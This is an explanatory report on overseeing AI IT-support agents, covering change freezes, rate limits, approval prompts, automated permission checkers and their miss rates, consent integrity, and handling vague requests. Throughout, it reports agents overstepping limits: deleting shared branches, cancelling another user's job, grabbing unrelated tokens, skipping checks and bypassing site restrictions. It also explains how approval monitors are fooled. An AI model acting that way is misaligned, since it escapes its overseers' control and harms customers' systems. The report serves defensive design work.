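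A change freeze should apply to the agent as it does to everyone else, and the provider can enforce it by removing the agent's write access until the freeze ends. Emergencies may justify an exception, but the agent shouldn't declare them itself, since apparent urgency was among the pressures that led agents to overstep in AuthorizationBench. The person with emergency authority can decide at the time or approve specific steps in advance, such as disconnecting an infected laptop. ITIL lets people postpone documentation in an emergency, but an agent doesn't need to because it can write the record as it works.

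### Why an agent needs limits on speed and spread

Change management has usually relied on people working slowly. A technician who misunderstands a setting might break it for three customers before one of them calls back. Copies of an AI support agent can work for hundreds of customers at once, all using the same model and instructions, so the same misunderstanding could break the setting for all of them in minutes.

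The number of systems that a repeated error damages is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time until someone stops it. Cloudflare's program withdrew about 22 blocks a minute for 50 minutes, or 1,100 in total. Atlassian staff identified the cause 75 minutes after the run started. If the script had deleted one site a minute, it would have deleted about 75 by then, not 883. That estimate is optimistic, because the first complaint might have come later if fewer customers had been affected. Still, nobody was waiting for the old app to be removed, so a slower script would have inconvenienced Atlassian very little.

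Staged rollout limits the damage further. A provider could have its agent apply a new fix to the provider's own systems first, then to one customer, and a day later to ten. The pauses need to be long enough for people to notice and report a fault. The early stages must also resemble the later ones. Atlassian's successful run on 30 sites was falsely reassuring because the identifiers for the other 883 came from a different request.

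A support agent's changes are harder to stage because they arrive as separate tickets. Suppose a faulty update breaks printing at 300 companies, and the agent responds to each complaint by changing the same security setting. Each ticket looks like a small standard change, but together they are a mass change that nobody has reviewed. An agent working on one ticket may not know about the other 299, so the provider has to count changes by type across all its customers, in software such as the gateway described earlier. After the first ten changes, the gateway could hold the rest until a person has looked at the results.

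The provider also needs a circuit breaker like the one Cloudflare is planning. It could suspend a type of change for every copy of the agent when customers reopen too many tickets or checks run after the change start to fail. DORA's 2019 report describes a similar limit for developers, which blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. A cap on the number of customers affected could work the same way, so that one careless approval couldn't authorize a change everywhere.

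Human reviewers can also become overloaded. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its testing and rollback capacity as the number of changes grew. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes teams under pressure from the volume of changes to review. Google Cloud (2025), presenting DORA's more recent research, warns that a higher volume leads to instability unless teams have strong automated tests and fast feedback. This evidence is from software development, but a support agent that proposes hundreds of normal changes a day would create the same problem. Puppet and CircleCI point out that even if only 1% of 500 weekly changes fail, the team has about one incident to deal with each working day.

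Rate limits will sometimes delay work that customers urgently need. If a fault locks out thousands of people, a cap of fifty password resets an hour would prolong the lockout. The same cap might slow a credential thief, so the agent shouldn't be able to raise it. A person with emergency authority should check the cause and then raise the cap for that one type of change, for a few hours.

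## When should the agent stop and ask before it acts?

Holding a change until a person approves it helps only if that person looks at it properly. Attention is limited, so a provider has to decide which of the agent's actions are worth a question. A simple rule compares what a question saves with what it costs. The agent should ask when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the customer doesn't want the action, *L* is the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action, *q* is the chance that the reviewer notices and stops an unwanted action, and *c* is the loss from the interruption. An agent that acts without asking causes an average loss of *p* × *L*. Asking reduces that loss by *p* × *q* × *L* on average, but the interruption adds a loss of *c*.

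Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent wants to change a setting on a mail server. There is a 1% chance that the customer doesn't want the change, the loss would then be $20,000, and a question takes up $30 of somebody's time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of unwanted changes saves $27 per question, so asking isn't worth it. One who catches 89% saves $178, and asking clearly is. The break-even point is a reviewer who catches 15%. (The two catch rates are real, and come from an experiment described below.)

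*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of calculation to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who applied it to single decisions about when software should step in.

### What the rule leaves out

Sometimes the agent must ask regardless of the expected loss. Suppose a requester has lost an attachment, and the agent could probably find a copy in a colleague's mailbox. The expected loss in dollars may be close to zero, but the agent must still ask because the colleague or the employer should decide who reads that mailbox. A normal change likewise needs its change authority's approval, even if it is very unlikely to go wrong. The expected-loss rule is therefore useful only for actions that somebody has already authorized the agent to take at its own discretion.

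Even then, the agent is a poor choice to supply the numbers. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, so by its own estimate there was little to lose. An agent that has misunderstood a situation will also misjudge whether it needs help. The provider and the customer can avoid this by setting the numbers in advance for each type of action and target. The customer needs a say because the provider often pays for the interruptions while the customer bears most of the loss.

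### How often people catch a bad action

The largest test of *q* is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work while Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

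The testers also got worse as the prompts piled up, a decline known as approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the mail-server example, asking a fresh reviewer saves $34, slightly more than the question costs, while asking a tired one saves $10. Every trivial question also makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next bad action, an effect the rule leaves out.

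In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The contrast suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are surely harmless. People may also reject a plan because they'd prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because the user had let every action through automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A support agent therefore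 shouldn't treat a series of quick approvals as a reason to stop asking.

The 13.6% figure has limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code or data at stake, and Anthropic was testing a feature it was about to make the default. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, which probably made them easier for an automated check to catch. A command that erases a disk is suspicious whatever the user asked for, but deleting the wrong customer's files can look routine.

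Reviewers did much better in smaller experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

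| Reviewers | How common bad actions were | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, barest prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most informative prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

One likely explanation is that people look harder when bad requests are common. The studies also differ in other ways, such as how plainly the prompts described the actions. Bad requests are rare on a real support desk, so the lowest figure is probably the best estimate for someone who approves changes all day.

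How often reviewers catch an unrequested action also depends on the action. Of the 34 people in Yan's study who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant phone an airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged whether an action was agreeable more than whether the user had requested it. A reviewer is most likely to approve a support agent's most plausible oversteps, such as correcting a second setting while it is changing the first.

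Reviewers also refuse good requests, and a fuller version of the rule would subtract the harm this does. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 8.3% of legitimate requests with the least informative prompt and 14.2% with the most informative one. If only one request in a hundred were bad, reviewers refusing at the higher rate would block about 18 good repairs for every bad one they stopped. People would probably be less suspicious if bad requests were that rare, but they would then also catch a smaller share of them.

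### Can software review the actions instead?

Several coding products now use a second model to approve commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes one design. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. For most other actions, a separate model checks the proposed action and sees what the user wrote. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the checker to approve. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If the checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

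The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to overstep. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but treated loosely related consent as consent to the specific action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Support tickets often contain similarly broad requests, such as "Do whatever it takes to get email working", which sounds like permission for almost anything.

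The check does far worse on vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting an unhealthy service, and the check let through 81.0% of the unsafe changes. Many passed because the agent edited a file directly, which the check doesn't cover, but the check also missed 70.3% of the unsafe changes it did review. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from real work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

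Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found out why permission checkers approved so many out-of-scope actions. They ran the same 128 tasks in three products. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer, human or automated, could have known about it. For instance, the study's answer key might allow deleting only the user's own files when the request never mentioned ownership.

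Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and component. The checkers now missed 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using stronger checking models had not reliably helped. When the agents restarted the tasks with the statement, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy requester's ticket would not be. Still, a provider that already knows the customer, the system and the owner can fill in much of the statement automatically.

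Codex's checker also made the mistake of letting a small *L* make up for a lack of permission. It rates how clearly the user authorized an action and, separately, how much damage the action could do. Even with the scope stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk. In 15 of those approvals, its reasoning mentioned that the effect was small or reversible.

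The text of a command can also mislead, since the same command can do different things on different machines. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command to clear out build files that deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means. The paper's system first runs each command in a sealed container, shows an automated reviewer what changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer objects. On a benchmark of risky development tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. This works for changes to files, but a support agent can't test an email to a customer or the restart of a live switch this way.

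In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click OK every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that it stopped planted instructions. Adding a tired human reviewer after the automated check would hardly help. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

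Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some of its customers who already do. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each step by hand when he works on production infrastructure, and engineers at two other companies don't let the agent contact colleagues on its own. A support agent spends much of its time doing these two things, changing live systems and writing to people.

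The advice is consistent with the 13.6% figure if carefully reviewing a few important changes differs from clicking through hundreds of commands. The rejection rate for plans suggests that it does, though Anthropic didn't test this by planting dangerous steps in plans.

### Fewer questions, at better moments

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement much like the three tiers in Amazon's VIGIL. Fixed rules allow some actions and forbid others, and a person sees only the rest. An automated check can cover the low-risk actions as well, since it uses few resources and isn't subject to fatigue. The agent can then save its questions for changes that need a person's authority or judgment.

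Asking customers to write the rules may not reduce the questions much. One group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action individually. The comparison is rough because the groups saw slightly different mixes of actions. "Ask" only postpones a decision, so a provider setting up a new customer should press for "allow" or "never" where possible.

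When the agent asks also matters. In AuthorizationBench, most agents that both overstepped and consulted the user overstepped before asking. Zhou and colleagues studied 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checking at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The researchers used a model to place each check, balancing the time spent confirming against the time spent redoing faulty work. The model therefore assumes that people can redo the work, which is not true of a deleted backup.

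For most tickets, the natural time to ask is after the agent has diagnosed the problem and before it makes the first change. It can then present one plan for the whole repair. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval as one way to reduce fatigue, and a reviewer may well read one plan more carefully than a dozen separate commands.

### What the question should contain

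Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. Suppose the agent in the backup example concludes that it can free enough space only by deleting last year's backups. A prompt that reads "Run cleanup on FS-02?" tells the approver almost nothing. A better one would read:

> May I delete the 12 monthly backups for 2025 from the Archive folder on server FS-02? This would free 410 GB, so tonight's backup can run. Anyone who needs to restore a file from 2025 will be affected, including the finance team. I found no other copy, so nobody can undo this. If I have no answer by 20:00, I will delete nothing, and tonight's backup will probably fail.

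This message states the exact target, the effect, who is affected, whether the action can be undone, and what happens if nobody answers. The number of items is also useful. A prompt that read "delete 883 customer sites" would have stopped an engineer at Atlassian. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, and an approver who sees that it isn't may want to phone the finance team first.

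Hossain and colleagues tested how this kind of information affects people's decisions. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave only a short description, 43.3% when it included the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The last version presented the same facts as a single statement of the consequence, with links to the supporting evidence, and people approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two versions could be chance, since only 20 people saw each version. The median decision took 16 seconds with the first version and 33 with the last. Compared with the first version, the last therefore raises *c* a little and *q* a good deal.

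The original instruction matters because an action can look harmless and still break it. In one scenario, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains. A support agent could do the same by sending a software vendor a bundle of logs that includes the customer's passwords. When the agent asks for approval, it should therefore repeat any restriction that applies and say where the material came from.

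### Tying the approval to the action

The user's approval has to be for the specific action the agent asked about. *POLAR* (2026), a research system that screens an agent's risky tool calls, looks for words such as "ok", "please" or "go ahead" in the user's last three messages and treats them as consent. But an "ok" from two messages earlier may have been about something else. An approval button attached to the specific change makes this mistake less likely.

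The agent must also do what the person approved. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls this consent integrity. In many coding products, the agent itself writes the description that the user approves. An attacker who has taken control of the agent can display "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the real command downloads and runs a malicious program. An honest agent can also describe its own command wrongly. Weng sets four requirements:

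1. Software outside the agent intercepts the real action and writes the description from it.
2. The description includes every effect that matters for security, such as permanent deletion or sending data elsewhere.
3. The question and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can't imitate or answer for itself.
4. The software records a hash of the approved action, a short code calculated from its exact contents, and refuses to run anything with a different hash.

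For a support agent, the hash should cover the resolved list of targets and the settings that the decision depended on, so that the agent has to ask again if either changes. A hash of the command alone would not have saved DataTalks.Club, where the state file changed but the command did not. The approval must also still be in force when the agent makes the change, as Santos-Grueiro's tests showed, and it should lapse once the agent has acted. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that consent traditionally ends with the action it was given for, so approval for one restart shouldn't cover a second.

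Weng built a prototype of the description and hash steps, but only assumed the interception and the secure channel. In a small demonstration, the prototype refused all three actions that had been swapped after approval. It did much worse at describing commands, letting 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs pass without a warning and marking 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect. Asking a person about each of those everyday commands would bring back approval fatigue. Trusting more programs would reduce the number of questions, but more abuse would be missed.

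The problem is easier for a support agent with a fixed set of tools, because the provider can write an accurate description of each tool in advance. Weng acknowledges that neither arrangement ensures the approver understands the description.

### When nobody answers

The agent should not treat silence as approval. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes software for authorizing agents' actions, tests delayed approvals and timeouts to make sure that missing information never counts as permission. The agent also should not act when a checker fails. The three products that Yang and colleagues tested all block an action if the checker returns no verdict. When Claude Code runs with no user present, repeated blocks end the run because there is nobody to ask.

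Waiting for approval can also harm the customer. If the backup disk is full at midnight and the approver arrives at nine, the customer goes a night without a backup. While it waits, the agent can do work that needs no approval, such as deleting the temporary files that a standard change covers. It can also pass its question to someone else who is authorized to approve the change, rather than to whoever is online. For that, the provider needs a record for each customer of who may approve which changes, who stands in for them, and how long the agent should wait before trying the next person.

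In an emergency, the cost of waiting becomes part of *c*. In the mail server example, suppose that each hour of delay costs the customer $500 and nobody will answer for four hours. The cost of asking rises from $30 to $2,030. That is far more than the $178 that even a very good reviewer would save, so under the rule, the agent should now act at once.

That conclusion holds only for emergency steps the customer has approved in advance, because serious harm from a delay doesn't give the agent authority to act. Without prior approval, the agent should keep trying to reach the approvers on record, prepare the change so that one of them can approve it immediately, and take only the steps it is already allowed to take.

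When the customer has approved several emergency steps, the agent should choose the narrowest one that contains the problem and tell an approver immediately.

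## What should the agent do when an instruction is vague or the permitted route is blocked?

An agent can follow every rule about approval and still exceed its authority if it decides what a vague request meant or finds a way around a refused login. In both cases someone else should provide the missing clarification or access, but improvising is the quickest way to close the ticket.

### Two misread requests

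Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents took more initiative than the user intended, and has published adapted versions of several. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and programmers keep branches both on their own computers and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

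In another case, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

These mistakes need different remedies. "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify what the user wants, so the agent has to ask. "Cancel my job" was probably clear to the person who typed it, and the agent only needed to find out which job was theirs, which it can look up if the cluster records who started each job. If the user has one job running, that is the one to cancel. If there are two, the agent should ask which one, and if there are none, it should report that instead of cancelling a job with a similar name.

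Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code's commands treats what the user's request states as authorized and anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. This strict rule is workable because the check doesn't cover reading files, so the agent can still choose which log to open first. A support agent could work similarly, choosing freely what to look at within its permitted access but never guessing at the target of a change.

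Under the same rules, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The agent can't rely on grammar to tell the two apart, because people also phrase orders as questions. "Could you restart the mail server?" is a request for a restart because it names a specific action, which "can we fix this?" doesn't. The agent should answer the vaguer question by saying what is wrong, what it would change and who has to agree. If the requester did mean "fix it", the misunderstanding adds one message to the exchange.

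### Settling what a request means

Suppose a sales manager writes, "Please remove the old accounts from the sales system." Assume that she is entitled to decide this, which the agent has to establish separately. It could then proceed as follows:

1. **Investigate with read-only access.** The agent finds 14 accounts that nobody has used for 90 days. Nine belong to people who have left the company, three to people on long leave, and two to programs that produce the year-end reports.
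2. **List the readings.** "Old" could mean that the person has left or that the account is unused. "Remove" could mean blocking sign-in or deleting the account with its data. Together these give four readings.
3. **Take the narrowest reading if it is harmless.** Under all four readings, the nine former employees should no longer be able to sign in. The agent can reverse a block in seconds, so it blocks those nine accounts, provided that a standard change covers this.
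4. **Ask one question that separates the other readings.** The agent could ask, "Do you want to keep former staff out, or to free up paid licences?" If she only wants to keep former staff out, the job is done. If she wants the licences, the agent knows that it must deal with unused accounts too.
5. **Prepare the change without applying it.** While it waits, the agent drafts a list of the accounts whose licences it could release. It leaves out the two that produce the year-end reports and explains why.

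Following the narrowest reading of an instruction can cause harm. If a security certificate has expired on two servers that share a website's traffic, renewing it on only one may leave half the visitors with an error. When a partial change would leave the system in a worse or inconsistent state, the agent should change nothing until it gets clarification.

Anthropic describes a similar division between gaps that an agent can fill by research and questions of preference that only the user can answer. In its example, an agent is filing travel expenses when the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Asking first is sensible if the drive lies outside the original task. A support agent doesn't need to ask before opening the logs of the server named in the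 ticket, but it should ask before searching someone's mailbox for information.

Listing the readings helps only if the agent then rules some out. In the OVERACT experiments described earlier, Zhang, Wan and colleagues told agents to restate the user's intent before acting. The agents still called 1.74 times as many tools as the task needed, compared with an average of about 1.72 without the instruction. Consulting another model may not help much either, because two models that agree on what a requester meant may just share a tendency to overreach. On average, both models in a pair called about 76% of the unneeded tools that either one called.

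### Do agents notice when information is missing?

An agent can ask for missing information only if it notices that something is missing. Much of the research on this uses software faults, because a program can test whether the repair works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real fault reports from software projects and had a language model shorten each one, removing details such as error messages. A second model played the user and answered questions using only the full report.

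In one experiment, researchers gave agents either a complete or a shortened report and recorded whether they asked any questions. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if something was unclear, a moderate one told it to check that it had everything it needed, and a strong one told it that asking was critical to success. The table gives results for four of the six models.

| Model and prompt | Failed to ask about a shortened report | Asked about a complete report |
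|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any prompt | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging Sonnet 4 to ask questions made it better at telling the two kinds of report apart. With Sonnet 3.5, the strong prompt mostly added needless questions. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked, although it was about as good as Sonnet 4 at repairing software. A provider therefore has to retest its standing instructions whenever it changes the model.

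The burden of needless questions depends on how many tickets are actually unclear. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 tickets lack something important. At the rates for the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 would ask about 82 of the unclear tickets and 27 of the complete ones. Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 90 unclear tickets and 324 complete ones, so it would catch eight more unclear tickets but ask almost 300 more needless questions. Requesters who keep getting pointless questions will start to answer without thinking.

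When agents had to ask questions, all six models fixed more of the faults described in the shortened reports. The largest gain was 74%, relative to the same model working without answers. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% of its own rate and Llama 54%. Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could ask, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

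Asking more questions didn't clearly lead to better repairs. Qwen asked about six questions per report and Sonnet 4 about four, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about details of the code that a user was unlikely to know. A support agent makes the same mistake if it asks a requester for an error code that is already in a log it can read. It should instead ask what the requester was trying to do when the fault appeared. *Asking What Matters* (2026) develops this idea by measuring which kinds of information most affect whether an agent completes its task, and using the results to train agents to ask for them.

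These findings apply only partly to support agents. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. The researchers also removed more detail than people usually leave out, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. Finally, an agent that failed to ask only produced a bad repair in a test environment, while a wrong guess on a live system might delete something.

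The OVERACT experiments measured how asking questions affects overstepping. Agents told to seek clarification called only 1.09 times as many tools as the tasks needed, the lowest figure for any instruction that didn't rely on knowing the right answer in advance. But they made just 74% of the necessary calls. That figure understates how much of the necessary work they could do, because a run that ended with a question was counted as having no calls, and nobody answered the question so that the agent could continue.

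Telling an agent to ask when in doubt also doesn't help when the agent has no doubt, as with the unstated rules in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The provider has to include such rules with the ticket, and the agent should save its questions for finding out what the requester wants.

### Why a refusal is information about authority

When a credential didn't match, the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. In another case, a command to release new software failed an automatic check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

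An agent trying to finish a job can mistake a deliberate restriction for a technical fault. Passwords do expire and checks do contain bugs, but a failed login can also mean that the customer never granted access or has withdrawn it. A failed check can mean that somebody foresaw this exact change and wanted to prevent it. For example, a check may block a database restart because a backup is running, and forcing the restart could ruin the backup.

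A refusal should therefore make the agent less confident that it has authority. Under the agency law described in the first section, an agent's authority depends on what it can reasonably believe the principal wants. The agent could at first assume that the customer had agreed to the change, because the customer had asked for the repair and supplied a working account, but the refusal is evidence against that assumption. Even if the refusal is a mistake, whoever controls the access should be the one to correct it.

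An error message gives the agent limited evidence of why a route is blocked. On the web, code 503 means a service is temporarily unavailable, while 403 means the server understood the request and refused it. But some systems report "not found" for things the user isn't allowed to see, so the agent can't always tell a missing file from a forbidden one.

A more dependable test is whether the alternative route goes through the same control or avoids it. Retrying after a timeout goes through the same control, and so does using the same account on a second server that the customer has listed for that purpose. Using another person's credential or turning off a check avoids the control. So does making a change through a command line after the firewall's management tool has rejected it, even if the customer gave the agent the command line for other work.

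After a refusal of this kind, the agent should stop attempting that change and continue with any work it is still permitted to do. Its report should include the exact refusal, what the agent was attempting, and who could grant the access, and should not describe the ticket as solved. The report is useful even if the refusal was a bug, because the customer learns about a broken check that would otherwise keep blocking people or, worse, lead them to bypass it.

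### How often agents work around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it shouldn't have. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups. In two groups, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, either to reach data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, or to get past limits in its own browsing tool. In the other two, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

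Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic withheld details of each case to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't judge how clearly the sites had marked their limits. The report shows that a current model sometimes treats a restriction as an obstacle to get past, but not how often.

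*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (individual responses). For the provider imagined earlier, whose agents make 100,000 tool calls a month, that would mean fewer than ten cases a month if each call took one completion.

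This rate is a poor measure of how an agent responds to refusals, because most calls are never refused. If one call in a thousand were refused, those 100,000 calls would include 100 refusals, and ten workarounds would be 10% of them. A provider should therefore measure the share of refusals that its agent works around. The gateway can log every refusal and what the agent tried next.

A provider also has to decide what happens after its software blocks the agent. Claude Code's automatic check usually lets the agent continue, but with an instruction not to work around the block. Some blocks are mistakes, so ending the session each time would waste a lot of work. Anthropic is stricter in its own test environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its environment. When the classifier flags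 an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Both responses make sense on a support desk. If the gateway blocks a restart because it's outside the agreed hours, the agent can keep diagnosing the problem and propose a restart for the evening. But if the agent searches for other credentials, or tries to turn off logging or access another customer's systems, the gateway should end the session, because the agent has departed from its task and there is little reason to trust what it does next.

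### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave. A support provider usually buys its model from a company like these, so that company's rules partly determine what the agent does when the provider's own instructions don't cover a situation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. It gives an example much like the deleted branches, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

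On a support desk, the developer is usually the provider and the user is the requester. The customer, whose systems the agent works on, has no rank of its own. The provider therefore has to write the customer's rules into the developer's instructions. Otherwise, the agent could give a requester's message priority over a company policy that it only found in a document.

Text from tools has no authority under this ranking unless a higher instruction gives it some. If a failed check prints a hint such as "use force to continue", the hint doesn't authorize the agent to force anything. The agent should still treat the refusal as evidence of what the system's owner allows, even though it is also text from a tool and has no authority as an instruction.

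OpenAI has revised the document since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part describes how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance to the old one, and objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. That weakness would matter for requests like the sales manager's, which have several reasonable readings.

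Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution. According to Anthropic, the document favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic also puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing.

Microsoft published its draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document centred on human control, which Microsoft intends to use for models from 2027 onwards. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is the plainest of the three instructions for an agent whose login is refused.

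The companies differ more in emphasis than in principle. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes agents that fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic leans towards stopping to ask. They also seem to treat past behaviour differently. OpenAI wants memories to inform how a model reads a request. Anthropic instructs its automated check to be more sceptical, and lists an earlier approval of a similar action among the things that have led the check to make mistakes. If the sales manager had asked for deletions last year, an agent could reasonably mention that in its question, but it shouldn't treat her earlier answer as a new one.

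There is little evidence on how well models follow any of these documents. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it, and THE Journal reports that Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. In AuthorizationBench, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic regularly went beyond what users had authorized. The benchmark did not test compliance with the developers' rules, but an agent that deletes something nobody asked it to delete is not following either company's rules.

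More encouragingly, Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. Anthropic presents this as a sign that its training works, but it doesn't compare the trained model with one that lacked this training, and the figures don't show whether Claude asks at the right moments. The company also acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how reliably different agents reveal their uncertainty.

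A provider can test this by rebuilding some past tickets in a sealed copy of its systems. In each run, it would withdraw a permission halfway through, leave a working credential in a nearby file, and record whether the agent uses it. If the agent never used the credential in 20 independent runs, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To bring that limit down to 1%, the provider would need about 300 runs without misuse.

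## What if the requester may not be entitled to the change?

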